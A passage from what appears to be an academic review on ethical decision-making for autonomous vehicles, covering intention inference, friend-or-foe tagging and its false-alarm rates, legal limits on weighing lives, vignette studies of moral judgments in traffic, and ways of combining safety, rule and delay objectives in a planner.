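The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 1 driver in 20 changes lanes at a certain spot, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. A car drifts towards the line, and drivers who are changing lanes are 10 times as likely to do this as drivers who aren't. The odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. The driver then indicates. If, among drivers who drift, those changing lanes are 20 times as likely to indicate as those who aren't, the odds rise to 200 to 19, a probability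 of about 91%.

The same method works badly for motives. Cecchini and colleagues contrast a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital with one speeding under the influence of alcohol. Speeding is about equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and seeing a car speed hardly changes the odds. Weaving would point towards alcohol, but an AV should keep clear of a weaving car whatever the reason. In most traffic, an AV can predict the manoeuvre, which matters a great deal, and would gain little from also knowing the motive, which is hard to infer.

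An AV's response to what someone might do next should be proportionate, even when the concern is well founded. Gibea and Uszkai give the example of a child standing alone on the pavement. The possibility that the child might run into the road should not by itself make an AV swerve into other cars. But even a modest probability is enough to justify slowing down, because slowing down has little downside.

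An AV's own passengers are an exception, since they could tell it why they are in a hurry. But if an "emergency" button made the ride faster, people who were late for work would also be tempted to press it. Connecting the button to the ambulance service would discourage most of them.

### Friend, neutral, enemy or malfunctioning

Dubljević's 2020 proposal directly addresses the character of other road users. He uses a functional equivalent of understanding intentions rather than trying to program the understanding itself. It is based on "identification friend or foe", a military technology that uses transponders to tell friendly aircraft and vehicles from hostile ones. On civilian roads, the categories would work roughly as follows.

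| Tag | Who receives it | Agent value | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | People who appear to obey the law | A+ | Normal treatment; an empty AV might give stranded people a lift |
| Neutral or unknown | People or vehicles harmlessly breaking the law | A? | None specified |
| Enemy | Those doing considerable harm, as in ramming or a hit-and-run | A- | Report a hit-and-run to police; detain harmlessly if possible |
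| Malfunctioning | A stalled vehicle, for example | None specified | Cross a no-passing line if this causes no immediate harm |

Dubljević built the proposal around the truck attack described earlier. In Nice, the attacker drove a 19-tonne truck almost 2 km in about five minutes. In the imagined version, AVs would record that the truck was repeatedly breaking the law in a way that threatened lives and transmit this to other AVs, which could then stop making way for it or block the road.

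In this example, the system infers bad character only from collisions with pedestrians, which it has already counted as a bad deed and a bad outcome. It could label a truck with an unconscious driver a bad agent for the same reason. Dubljević's extra category for malfunctioning vehicles would suit that truck better, but for at least the first few seconds, it could look the same from outside as a truck driven by a bad agent.

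Harmless rule-breaking is so common that on some roads the neutral tag would apply to a large share of the traffic. It would then give a planner almost no help in deciding whom to watch.

### How often an enemy tag would be wrong

Attacks are extremely rare, so even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet checks 10 million vehicles in a day and one of them is being used in an attack. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly tags 1 innocent vehicle in 10,000.

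- Expected correct tags: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- Expected false tags: 9,999,999 × 0.0001 = about 1,000
- Chance that a tagged vehicle is an attacker: 0.99 / 1,001 = about 0.1%

About 1,010 innocent drivers would be tagged for every attacker caught. The real ratio would be worse, because the example assumes one attack per 10 million vehicles each day, and no country at peace has anything close to that many. Dubljević acknowledges that France had no more ramming incidents after Nice. Even at the assumed rate, half of the tags would be right only if the detector wrongly tagged no more than about 1 innocent vehicle in 10 million.

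A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it were equally accurate and fully independent, it would cut the expected number of false tags from 1,000 to 0.1, and about 91% of tagged vehicles would be attackers. But the same event, such as a driver swerving around debris, is likely to mislead several AVs watching the same truck. If the second check confirmed 10% of the false tags, 100 would remain, and only about 1% of tagged vehicles would be attackers.

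Dubljević could fairly reply that his tag depends on actual ramming, and that hardly any innocent driver hits one pedestrian after another, so the false alarm rate might be far below 1 in 10,000. This reply is more convincing if the system waits for repeated collisions than if it has to decide within the first couple of seconds, as in his example. Waiting could still be useful, because twenty seconds of observation would have taken up less than 10% of the Nice attack's duration, although people would have died in that time.

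How certain a tag needs to be also depends on what the AV does next. Leaving a larger gap does so little harm that a 0.1% chance of danger may justify it. A roadblock is harder to assess. With 1,010 mistaken tags for every correct one, and 50 lives saved by each correct block, blocking every tagged vehicle would save more lives than it took only if fewer than about 1 in 20 mistaken blocks killed someone. A slow, visible roadblock might meet that condition, but ramming the truck off the road would not.

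### Forged signals, tracking and punishment

Some people would also try to abuse the tags. A stolen lorry would presumably still carry a valid transponder, so AVs would treat it as a friend until it hit someone. An attacker could report an innocent car as an enemy, or send a false "malfunctioning" signal to get AVs to cross a no-passing line. Digital signatures can show which device sent a message, but not whether the message is true.

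Checking each report against the AV's own sensors would help, but sensors can be fooled too. Chen and colleagues cite one team that used low-cost laser equipment to make a vehicle detect objects that weren't there, and another that fooled systems combining several types of sensor. The defence is therefore to limit what any single report can make the vehicle do.

Tags raise a privacy problem even when everyone is honest. A tag can follow a vehicle from street to street only if AVs can recognise that vehicle again, which means collecting records of where people drive. Giving pedestrians a friend tag would extend this tracking to people who have no vehicle. Santoni de Sio, who was rapporteur for a European Commission expert group on driverless mobility, notes that the group's 2020 report made recommendations on privacy and fairness as well as road safety.

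AVs can get much of the safety benefit without identifying anyone. Nearby AVs could share a warning that a truck at a certain position is moving dangerously, and delete it after a few minutes. Dubljević also suggests using facial recognition to limit the number of people hurt in a collision, but software can count people without identifying them.

A deeper objection concerns punishment. Blocking a truck to stop it killing people is prevention, and it should end when the danger does. In Dubljević's scenario, AVs with passengers would give the attackers' lives no weight against a pedestrian's, which looks more like a penalty, imposed in seconds and without a hearing. He does not say how long a tag would last or how someone could contest it. Reporting a hit-and-run to the police is much easier to defend, because people then investigate the case.

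The same issue arises with far smaller offences. Gros and colleagues include the moral responsibility of a pedestrian who crosses without looking, on the theory that people who create a risk should bear more of it. In *All things equal*, a set of interviews with AV experts, 10 participants thought obeying the rules was paramount, and some held being on the "wrong" side of the road against a pedestrian. One participant objected that the idea of jaywalking "strips people of their own public space".

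The majority view has some merit, because people need to be able to rely on the rules. A pedestrian on the pavement has good reason to expect that no car will mount it. But carelessness on a crossing would bring a small fine at most, and a planner that shifted serious risk onto the careless pedestrian could kill them for the same offence. Rule-breaking helps predict where someone will go and may matter to liability afterwards, but neither use requires the vehicle to value the person less.

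### Personal characteristics the law puts off limits

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. When an accident is unavoidable, they forbid any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. The rules were advisory, but Chen and colleagues credit them with shaping European regulation. Professional codes, such as that of the engineering association IEEE, also prohibit discrimination on grounds like race and disability.

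Germany made part of this binding in its 2021 act on automated driving, which added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Section 1e requires an AV's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. Where danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weigh them further by personal characteristics. The section does not list these characteristics, so the commission's examples remain a useful guide. Lawmakers have since amended the Road Traffic Act, most recently through a law of 12 May 2026, so developers should check the 2021 wording against the current text.

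The constitutional reasoning goes beyond discrimination. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), sets out the argument that people must not be reduced to objects and are all of equal worth. Letting algorithms decide who lives or dies could therefore be understood as approving the unequal value of lives. On that view, a characteristic does not become acceptable just because most people would use it. Cecchini and colleagues note that participants in the Moral Machine, a huge online experiment on unavoidable crashes, tended to save younger people over older ones, but a German AV may not copy that preference.

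The ban still allows software to recognise a child. Gros and colleagues connect age with two attributes: vulnerability, and "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain length of life. Slowing down near a child because children are easily hurt and may run into the road is ordinary careful driving, but the German rule forbids choosing to hit a 70-year-old because a child has lived fewer years. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to examine how the planner uses it.

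It is less clear whether an enemy tag counts as a personal characteristic. Its defenders can argue that it does not, because it records conduct rather than a trait such as age or sex. A tag based on someone's criminal record would be much closer to a judgment of the person. Either way, using such a tag to give someone's life less weight in an unavoidable crash would invite a legal challenge that using it to keep a safe distance would not.

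Giving everyone equal weight in the planner does not guarantee equal protection either. Chen and colleagues mention research that found significant differences in pedestrian detection by gender or race. If a perception system recognises some people later than others, the vehicle has less time to brake for them.

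## How people weigh the inputs in ordinary traffic

Once a vehicle has a reading for character, rule-keeping and outcome, someone has to decide how much each one counts. A research group based mainly at North Carolina State University has tried to measure, in two papers, how people weigh these inputs in everyday driving. Both papers use vignettes, which are short described or filmed situations that participants judge, and no life is at stake in any of them. The results differ on which input counts most, and even on whether keeping a traffic rule makes a driver's conduct more acceptable.

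### A school run and a sick cat

*Morality on the road* surveyed people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, recruited through a mailing list and university departments in the US and Canada. The researchers expected philosophers to hold definite views about moral theory, which would make any effect of those views easier to see. Of the 306 people who finished the survey, they dropped 32 who had given the same answer to every question in a set, which left 274.

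Each philosopher read two stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late taking a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or accelerates to beat the red light. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because the car has a minor accident. In the other, a man who is either compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog is driving his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. He either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and he either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

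Each story had three details that could each take two forms, making eight versions, and every philosopher saw one randomly chosen version of each story. They rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10, once for themselves and once for society. The two answers were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

Of the three inputs, keeping the rule raised the rating most, by 2.73 points on average. Good character raised it by about 2.1 points, a figure inferred from the test statistics, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The researchers had tentatively predicted this order. A good outcome and a kept rule each raised the rating more for a good driver than for a bad one.

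The results behind these averages differed greatly between the stories. The three inputs, together with the philosophers' own moral leanings, accounted for about 49% of the variation in ratings of the school run. They accounted for only about 8% in the cat story, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that this story failed to convey the intended differences. A man who takes his disabled mother's cat to hospital may seem fairly kind regardless of his attitude to stray dogs.

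They dropped the cat story and repeated the analysis with the school run alone. All three inputs still mattered, but character and rule-keeping now had nearly equal effects. The test statistic is slightly larger for rule-keeping (94 against 87), while the printed effect size is larger for character (0.15 against 0.12). The two measures should rank the inputs in the same order within a single analysis of this kind, so the 2.73 overstates the evidence that rule-keeping counts most. That evidence also now rests on one story about a parent at a traffic light.

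### The same stories in text and on video

Cecchini and colleagues then tried slightly adapted versions of both stories on a larger group. They wrote to nearly 4,000 ethicists who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and 796 took part. The team excluded 339 for incomplete answers, near-uniform answers or signs of being a bot. Of the remaining 457, 231 read the stories and 226 watched computer-generated clips of the same events. Each person again judged one school run and one trip with the cat.

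Across the whole sample, good character raised the rating by 2.39 points and a good outcome by 1.05. Rule-keeping added 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results look very different when readers and viewers are separated. The table shows how many points each good input added compared with its bad counterpart, alongside results from the 2025 paper and a later experiment with students.

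| Participants and medium | Good character | Rule kept | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers, text (2025) | about +2.1 | +2.73 | +1.08 |
| 231 ethicists, text (2026) | +1.06 | -1.37 | +1.97 |
| 226 ethicists, video (2026) | +3.72 | +1.66 | +0.13 |
| 146 students, 360-degree video, personal rating (2026) | +3.27 | +0.88 | +0.73 |

Rule-keeping looked unimportant overall because ethicists who read the stories preferred the rule-breakers, while those who watched them preferred the rule-keepers, and the two effects cancelled out. Both differences are more than six times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Outcome was the most influential input for readers but had no detectable effect on viewers.

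The team also compared statistical models with and without an overall effect of rule-keeping, and the data favoured leaving it out by a factor of about 12.6. This result describes the average fairly, but an engineer who relied on it would remove the rule term from the planner, even though rule-keeping clearly affected the ratings in both groups.

The medium can't be the whole explanation either. The philosophers in the 2025 paper read nearly the same text as the readers in the 2026 paper, but they favoured rule-keeping by 2.73 points. The two groups of readers differ by 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0-point gap between readers and viewers in the 2026 paper. The wording or the kind of person who answered may also have made a difference. Nothing in the 2026 paper suggests that the rule-keeping and rule-breaking conditions were mislabelled, but with a reversal this large, it would be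 sensible to check that first.

The cat story may also be part of the explanation. Cecchini and colleagues kept it despite its poor fit in 2025, and do not report results by story. If readers had favoured rule-keeping by 1 point in the school run, the cat story would have needed an effect of about -3.7 to produce the average of -1.37. That would be extreme, but separate figures for each story would show whether something like it happened.

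### What a planner would do with these weights

Suppose an AV is approaching a yellow light with another car close behind. If it brakes, it keeps the rule, but the car behind will bump into it. If it drives on, it crosses on red and nobody is hurt. Assume for simplicity that both outcomes are certain and that a designer simply adds up the points in the table. The AV's character is the same either way, so it drops out, and the comparison becomes:

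advantage of braking = weight of keeping the rule - weight of avoiding the collision

- Philosophers, text: 2.73 - 1.08 = 1.65
- Ethicists, text: -1.37 - 1.97 = -3.34
- Ethicists, video: 1.66 - 0.13 = 1.53
- Students, video: 0.88 - 0.73 = 0.15

The AV would brake under three sets of weights and run the light by a clear margin under one. With the students' weights, the choice is almost a tie, and a small change in either number would reverse it.

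A negative weight on rule-keeping would also be strange in a planner, because it would reward the AV for running the light even on an empty road, with no collision to avoid. The ethicists who read the stories surely didn't mean that. They probably saw something in these particular stories that excused the driver, and a single weight for rule-keeping applies that excuse even in situations where it isn't valid.

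A different problem with the video weights is that they give a minor collision almost no importance, which safety engineers would not accept. Cecchini and colleagues studied judgments of a driver's conduct, and people can reasonably think that a careful driver who has a minor accident did nothing wrong. A planner still has to try to prevent the accident. The weight people give to outcome when judging conduct, even if measured perfectly, could therefore be the wrong weight for choosing a path.

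Averaging the results across media would not solve these problems, because the resulting rule weight would be near zero and describe neither group. A designer could choose the medium that best matches how people will encounter AVs. Cecchini and colleagues point out that outside observers usually judge real traffic by sight, which favours video. A pedestrian at the crossing does judge by sight, but most people who hear about an AV accident will read about it afterwards, as will many of the officials who decide what happens to the company.

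### Why readers and viewers may have differed

Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for why the ethicists preferred rule-breakers in the written scenarios. Besides the possibility that readers saw the violations as minor or justified, they suggest that a written violation may stand out less than the character and the outcome, and that readers may fill in missing circumstances differently.

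If the violation only stood out less, its effect should shrink towards zero, not change sign. The idea that readers imagined an excuse fits the reversal better, because a parent who speeds up for a late child may seem more devoted than one who stops. But the philosophers in 2025 could have imagined the same excuse, and evidently they either didn't or didn't accept it.

In an earlier plan for the video experiments, *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) proposed asking participants for an overall verdict and whether they could describe the protagonist, the action and the outcome as bad. The 2026 results cover only overall acceptability, to the participant and to society. Separate ratings of the action might have shown whether readers thought running the light was bad but outweighed, or not bad at all.

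The team was surprised to find no effect of outcome on video, since a crash on screen ought to be hard to ignore. They suggest that the clips' opening scenes of striking cruelty to a child or a stray dog may have distracted viewers from the minor accident at the end. De Freitas and Hafri (2024) offer some indirect support in *Moral thin-slicing*. They found that people could pick out moral transgressions in pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second, because they very quickly saw who was doing what to whom and how much harm it involved. This quick recognition cannot explain why viewers also cared about the traffic rule, since a car passing a stop sign doesn't have the obvious wrongdoer and victim of a scene where a parent mistreats a child.

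The order in which people learn information may matter too. *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* lists as a limitation that participants always learn about character first, then the deed, then the outcome. People observing an AV often see the collision first, then find out who had the right of way, and may never learn anything about character. The text and the video followed the same order, so order alone cannot explain the difference between them, though it could make a vivid first scene more influential.

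Other experiments do not show a consistent effect of medium. Cecchini and colleagues review an earlier study that found no significant difference between text, desktop video and immersive virtual reality when people chose whom to sacrifice in a crash. Other research on such dilemmas found that immersion made people more concerned with consequences, the opposite of what happened with the ethicists.

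Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) provide a useful comparison in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* because they asked about AVs directly. They gave 103 students black-and-white diagrams of traffic scenes and, about a year later, showed 101 other students 3D animations of the same scenes. Both groups also had a written description. The students rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what the AV should do.

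Animation made harm to people seem more important in this experiment. In low-danger scenes, the relevance of physical damage to people rose from 3.58 to 3.77, while the relevance of damage to the car fell from 3.81 to about 3.1. The relevance of the AV's obedience to the law did not change significantly. In the ethicists' ratings, by contrast, animation removed the effect of outcome and restored the expected effect of rule-keeping.

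The results do not strictly contradict each other, because Gros and colleagues asked what should count before anything had happened, and none of their scenes began with a cruel driver. But the results do rule out a simple correction, such as always adding weight to outcomes when the data come from text. The medium also affected how dangerous a scene seemed. Students correctly recognised low-danger scenes 60% of the time with diagrams and 50% with animations. If weights depend on the hazard, changing the medium could alter them just by making the same road look more dangerous.

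### Students in a surrounding display

In their second experiment, Cecchini and colleagues used eight projectors to surround groups of up to 25 students with video. After exclusions, 146 students from one large public university remained. The team added three stories to the original two: a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital meets a cow in the road, a woman on a narrow mountain road has to give way to an ambulance, and a fire marshal deals with a riot. Each student rated 15 clips, three from each story.

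All three inputs shifted ratings in the direction the ADC model predicts. Character had by far the largest effect, adding 3.27 points to personal acceptability and 2.83 to acceptability to society. Rule-keeping added about 0.9 on both scales, and a good outcome added 0.73 and 0.83 respectively. Students also rated the drivers about half a point more acceptable to themselves than to society, whereas the ethicists' two ratings had been almost interchangeable. A designer using the students' data would therefore have to decide whether an AV should meet people's own standards or the stricter ones they attribute to everyone else.

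Cecchini and colleagues find it encouraging that the results come closer to the model as the presentation becomes more realistic. The evidence for this trend is thin. The written stories of 2025 were the plainest presentation, yet they supported all three predictions, while the ethicists' video supported only two. Apart from realism, the student experiment also differed from the ethicists' in using different people, adding stories, and showing each person many contrasting versions. Someone who watches a series of kind and cruel drivers can easily notice that character is what changes, and may pay more attention to it.

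The team also did not show the students the clips in which character, deed and outcome were all good or all bad. The ADC model makes its firmest predictions about these two cases, so the experiment could not test those predictions.

The omission also unbalances the remaining clips. In each story, two of the three rule-breaking versions have a good driver, but only one of the three rule-keeping versions does. Because character is worth about three points, a plain average would make rule-breaking look better than it is. The team's main analysis corrects for this by estimating all three effects together, which works well if each input adds the same amount regardless of the others. The 2025 paper found that this assumption does not quite hold.

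This imbalance may explain one of the paper's odder results. Students whose answers leaned towards rule-based ethics rated rule-keeping 0.39 points *lower* than rule-breaking. Suppose that these students actually valued the inputs exactly as the whole group did. The difference between the plain averages would be:

0.88 - (3.27 / 3) - (0.73 / 3) = about -0.45

The subtractions are there because good drivers and good outcomes are each more common among the rule-breaking clips, by one clip in three. If the team compared plain averages at this step, rule-minded students would appear to dislike rule-keeping even though they valued it. By the same arithmetic, the effect of character among students who leaned towards virtue ethics should be larger than the 1.30 points the team found, so the imbalance in the clips may not be the full explanation. The team warns against treating these patterns as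 proof that the groups differ.

### From an abusive parent to an impatient car

Character was the only input that raised acceptability in every version of these experiments. Cecchini and colleagues want to confirm this in a first-person experiment before recommending that developers build signs of good character into an AV's driving style.

The size of the effect almost certainly doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. The 3.72-point difference comes from comparing a loving parent with an abusive one, or a kind man with a violent animal hater. No two AVs will differ that much. If following a cyclist too closely showed even a tenth as much bad character as abusing a child, and the effect grew in proportion, it would lower the rating by about 0.4 points. Nobody has tested either assumption. The team accepts that such strong cues may have exaggerated the influence of character over the other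 inputs, and proposes varying driving style or intentions more subtly.

The cues also convey the wrong kind of character for this purpose. *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* argued that people in traffic deserve to be judged as drivers, passengers or pedestrians, and not by their morality elsewhere. That principle excludes how someone treats a child at home or a stray dog on the street. The paper proposed conveying character through driving instead, such as steady or weaving progress and helping or hindering other road users. An AV only drives, so its designers need to know how much the driving itself counts.

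Every vignette in both papers has a human driver. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) suggest that the public may react more critically to accidents involving AVs than to those involving human drivers. If so, the outcome should carry more weight in judgments of an AV than in judgments of a parent on the school run. Researchers could easily test this by showing half of the participants the same clip with an AV in place of the driver, though they would first need a way to show a considerate or inconsiderate AV.

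The samples are also narrow. They consist of philosophers, scholars interested in bioethics, and students at one university, and the researchers acknowledge that most come from Western, educated and wealthy populations. Neither paper covers the people with the most road experience, such as bus drivers, couriers and traffic police. Cecchini and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they held a driving licence, how often they drove or how well they knew the local rules, all of which could easily affect how serious running a stop sign seems. All participants judged as onlookers who knew how each journey had ended.

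### Whether agreement among ethicists supports a shared standard

Participants' moral theory seemed to make no difference to how they weighed the inputs, which the researchers consider the most promising finding for AVs. In both papers, participants answered 11 questions about what matters to them in moral situations, such as whether people have good intentions, respect rules or cause suffering. The researchers used the answers to sort participants into virtue ethicists, deontologists and consequentialists, then tested whether each group gave more weight to the input that its theory emphasises. The differences between groups were not statistically significant among the philosophers or the ethicists.

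In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević said the 2025 result showed that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" about driving. He argued that the findings could therefore be generalised and that the technique had great potential for training AI. If he is right, designers could avoid disputes between moral theories by using one set of weights that all sides accept.

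The lack of a significant difference does not show that deontologists agree with everyone else, because the 2025 sample contained only 37 of them. Each rated one version of each story, so on average fewer than five rated any given version. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that deontologists could have given rule-keeping 1.5 points more weight than everyone else, which is more than half of the average effect, without the difference reaching significance.

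The researchers also tried estimating separate weights for each philosopher and found no differences between the groups. This result adds little, because one person's ratings of two stories are not enough to determine three weights.

The division of the philosophers into schools is doubtful. The 159 whom the researchers classed as virtue ethicists scored higher on deontology than those classed as deontologists (5.47 against 5.15 out of 7) and higher on utilitarianism than those classed as utilitarians (5.93 against 5.53). They look more like people who think all of these considerations matter than like virtue ethicists. Since they made up 58% of the sample, much of the apparent agreement between rival schools may be agreement among people who don't belong to one.

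The 2026 paper provides better evidence. Its three groups of ethicists had 142 to 149 people each, so a difference of about 0.7 points between two groups would probably have shown up. For the students' personal ratings, the data favoured, by a factor of about 63, a model in which moral leaning made no difference, which is positive evidence that the groups' ratings were similar. However, the researchers sorted these participants by comparing standardised scores, so a "deontologist" in this paper is someone who cares more about rules than about intentions or happiness, relative to the rest of the sample, and who may not accept deontology as a theory.

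Even if the convergence is real, it doesn't establish which weights to use. Neither the philosophers in the 2025 study nor the ethicists in the 2026 study divided significantly by moral theory. But the philosophers favoured rule-keeping on average, while the ethicists who read nearly the same stories favoured rule-breaking. A designer can't build a shared standard from both results, because they imply opposite actions at the same traffic light. Dubljević's generalisation depends on the next experiment producing the same answer, and agreement between schools within one experiment doesn't guarantee that.

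Individuals can disagree even when their schools agree on average. *Morality on the road* reports more variation within the schools than between them, so two consequentialists could differ about the parent at the yellow light more than the average consequentialist differs from the average deontologist. The average judgment could still serve as a compromise, but many people in every school would reject it.

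Cecchini and colleagues suggest that ethicists may have agreed because the situations were ordinary and involved little conflict between major principles. This explanation is plausible. They leave open whether ethicists would still agree when more is at stake.

Because of this convergence, a team that wants to measure weights for ordinary, low-stakes traffic probably doesn't need to recruit equal numbers of deontologists and consequentialists, or to offer a different ethical setting for each. It would do better to spend the money on more stories that involve an AV, showing them as both text and video and asking separately whether each manoeuvre was wrong.

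## Combining several inputs into one score

Even a designer who knows how much each input matters still needs a rule for combining them. Take the cyclist again, and suppose the designer grades three paths from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), using these invented numbers:

| Path | Danger | Rule breach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the solid line | 2 | 4 | 0 |

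Four common rules produce three different choices:

| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | danger + breach + delay | Cross the line (6, against 7 and 9) |
| Sum with an interaction | danger + breach + delay + 0.5 × danger × breach | Squeeze past (7, against 9 and 10) |
| Strict priority | lowest danger, then lowest breach, then lowest delay | Stay behind |
| Hard limit, then a sum | discard any path with danger above 3, then add up | Cross the line (6, against 9) |

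The interaction term reflects the sensible idea that breaking a rule is worse when it is also dangerous. Here it leads the AV to squeeze past the cyclist, because it raises the penalty for crossing the line without making the squeeze any safer. The rule for combining inputs is therefore also an ethical setting, and a designer has to test it on complete choices between maneuvers.

### What a weighted sum will trade away

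In a weighted sum, the inputs trade off at fixed rates. With equal weights, one point of danger counts the same as one point of delay, whether the path is nearly safe or already very dangerous. A rate that looks reasonable by itself can still allow far too much danger.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer a simple check. It compares a completed trip, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Suppose these score 100, 0 and -1,000. Driving beats staying parked whenever

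chance of success × 100 > chance of a crash × 1,000

If the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a completed trip, the software would choose driving over staying parked as long as it completed more than 10 trips per crash. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 completed trips per crash would need a penalty 100,000 times the reward, or 10 million for a reward of 100.

Knox and colleagues could compare the crash with staying parked for nine published reward functions, the formulas that score a driving agent while it learns. Seven scored the crash higher. None of the nine required driving safer than the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The functions come from research projects that are several years old, one of them set in a racing game. The check is still worth running on any weighted sum, especially since all eight groups that described their design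 process had tuned their formulas by trial and error.

Weighted sums also miss some compromises, as *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out. Suppose one path has danger 0 and delay 10, another has danger 10 and delay 0, and a third has 6 of each. Neither extreme beats the middle path on both measures. But if lower scores are better and the two weights add up to 1, no choice of weights will select the middle path, because it always scores 6 while at least one of the extremes scores 5 or less. A planner that minimised the larger of the two weighted values could select it. With equal weights, the middle path would score 3 and the extremes 5.

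### When good character and a kept rule add up to more

The philosophers' ratings of the late parent at the yellow light show that people do not simply add the inputs either. *Morality on the road* gives these averages, on the scale from 1 to 10:

| | Rule broken | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Good character | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Starting from the worst case, keeping the rule adds 1.80 and good character adds 1.72. A plain sum therefore predicts 2.87 + 1.80 + 1.72 = 6.39 for a good parent who stops. The philosophers gave that parent 7.77, which is 1.38 more. An interaction term can absorb the difference. With A and D equal to 1 when good and 0 when bad:

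acceptability = 2.87 + 1.72A + 1.80D + 1.38(A × D)

Keeping the rule now adds 1.80 points to the score when the parent is abusive and 3.18 when the parent is caring. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0056), but given the standard errors of the four averages, it could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 2.5 points. Similarly, a good outcome adds 0.76 points for a bad driver and 2.08 for a good one.

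It is less clear that the philosophers were consciously giving a bonus for consistency. They may have been doing something closer to multiplying, since keeping the rule raised the rating by nearly the same proportion for the bad parent (63%) and the good one (69%). The scale may also have produced the apparent bonus, because ratings could not go below 1. If the abusive parent who ran the light would have averaged 1.49 on a scale with no floor, the plain sum would have been exactly right.

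The interaction matters only when a planner weighs these four cases against something else, because their ranking is the same with or without it. If each minute of delay lowered the score by one point, keeping the rule would be worth a wait of 1.8 minutes to the bad driver and 3.2 minutes to the good one. An AV that copied this pattern would have less reason to stop at lights if its driving style were aggressive, which would be undesirable.

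### Priorities and limits

A designer who thinks that some things should never be traded off against others can rank them instead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a 2019 paper on ranked driving rules, assumes that an AV will sometimes have to break a rule for a greater cause. Each rule in a rulebook therefore measures how badly a path violates it. For example, a rule can measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so that the planner can choose a lighter impact when it cannot avoid one.

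*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines path x as at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. A strict order from top to bottom and a weighted sum with every rule at the same rank are both special cases. The designer may also leave two rules unranked, which is honest when society has not decided between them, but the AV then needs a tie-breaker to choose a path.

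Under strict priority, no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. This gives absurd results when the planner measures danger finely. If passing the cyclist carried a risk of 1.0001 in a million and waiting carried 1 in a million, the AV would stay behind the cyclist for the length of the road. Two paths almost never have exactly equal risk, so the rules below danger would hardly ever affect the choice. In practice, the designer has to decide which differences in risk are too small to count.

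Applying a hard limit before summing the inputs avoids that problem. This method treats danger above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and weighs danger below it against other considerations. Geisslinger and colleagues' maximum acceptable risk works this way. The designer has to defend the exact position of the limit, since a tiny change in estimated risk can decide whether a path is available.

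In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) compared a weighted sum with a threshold rule on about 4,400 recorded situations at an intersection, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing. In one of their examples, a driver can wait, which scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, or turn in front of an oncoming car, which scores -0.9 for safety and 1 for progress. If the two weights add up to 1, waiting has the higher total when the safety weight is above about 0.39. Seeing the driver wait therefore shows only that the safety weight is somewhere in that range.

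The threshold rule scores an action as follows:

score = safety, if safety is at or below the threshold; otherwise, progress

This is weaker than a strict safety limit because an unsafe action can still score higher than a safe one. Suppose the safety threshold is 0. A safe action with safety 0.2 and progress -0.5 scores -0.5, while an unsafe action with safety -0.3 scores -0.3 and is chosen. To enforce the limit, an AV would need to discard unsafe actions before comparing scores.

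Weighted sums could account for every recorded choice, but that is weak evidence for them because the researchers could fit a new weight to each situation. A better test is how well each version predicted choices in situations held back from the fitting. On that test, the weighted version did better at the intersection and the roundabout, and the threshold version did better at the crossing, where drivers were more cautious. That is some reason to use thresholds around pedestrians and weighted sums between cars, though the results only describe what drivers do.

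### Augmented utilitarianism and its goal function

The most complete attempt to measure weights for an AV comes from a different theory than the ADC model. Augmented utilitarianism, which Aliman and Kester developed, keeps the utilitarian idea of scoring outcomes but widens what goes into the score. It also counts who is acting, what they do and how vulnerable the person at risk is, and it leaves society to decide how much each of these matters. Gros and colleagues call the resulting formula an ethical goal function, and in their 2025 methodology paper they give its simplest form as a weighted sum:

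U(x) = w₁u₁(A₁(x)) + w₂u₂(A₂(x)) + …

x is a possible state of the world, each A is a morally relevant attribute of it, u turns the attribute into a utility, and w is its weight. The theory assumes that people will revise the function as values change. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) places it in the part of an AV's software that reasons with explicit symbols, alongside the parts that learn from data.

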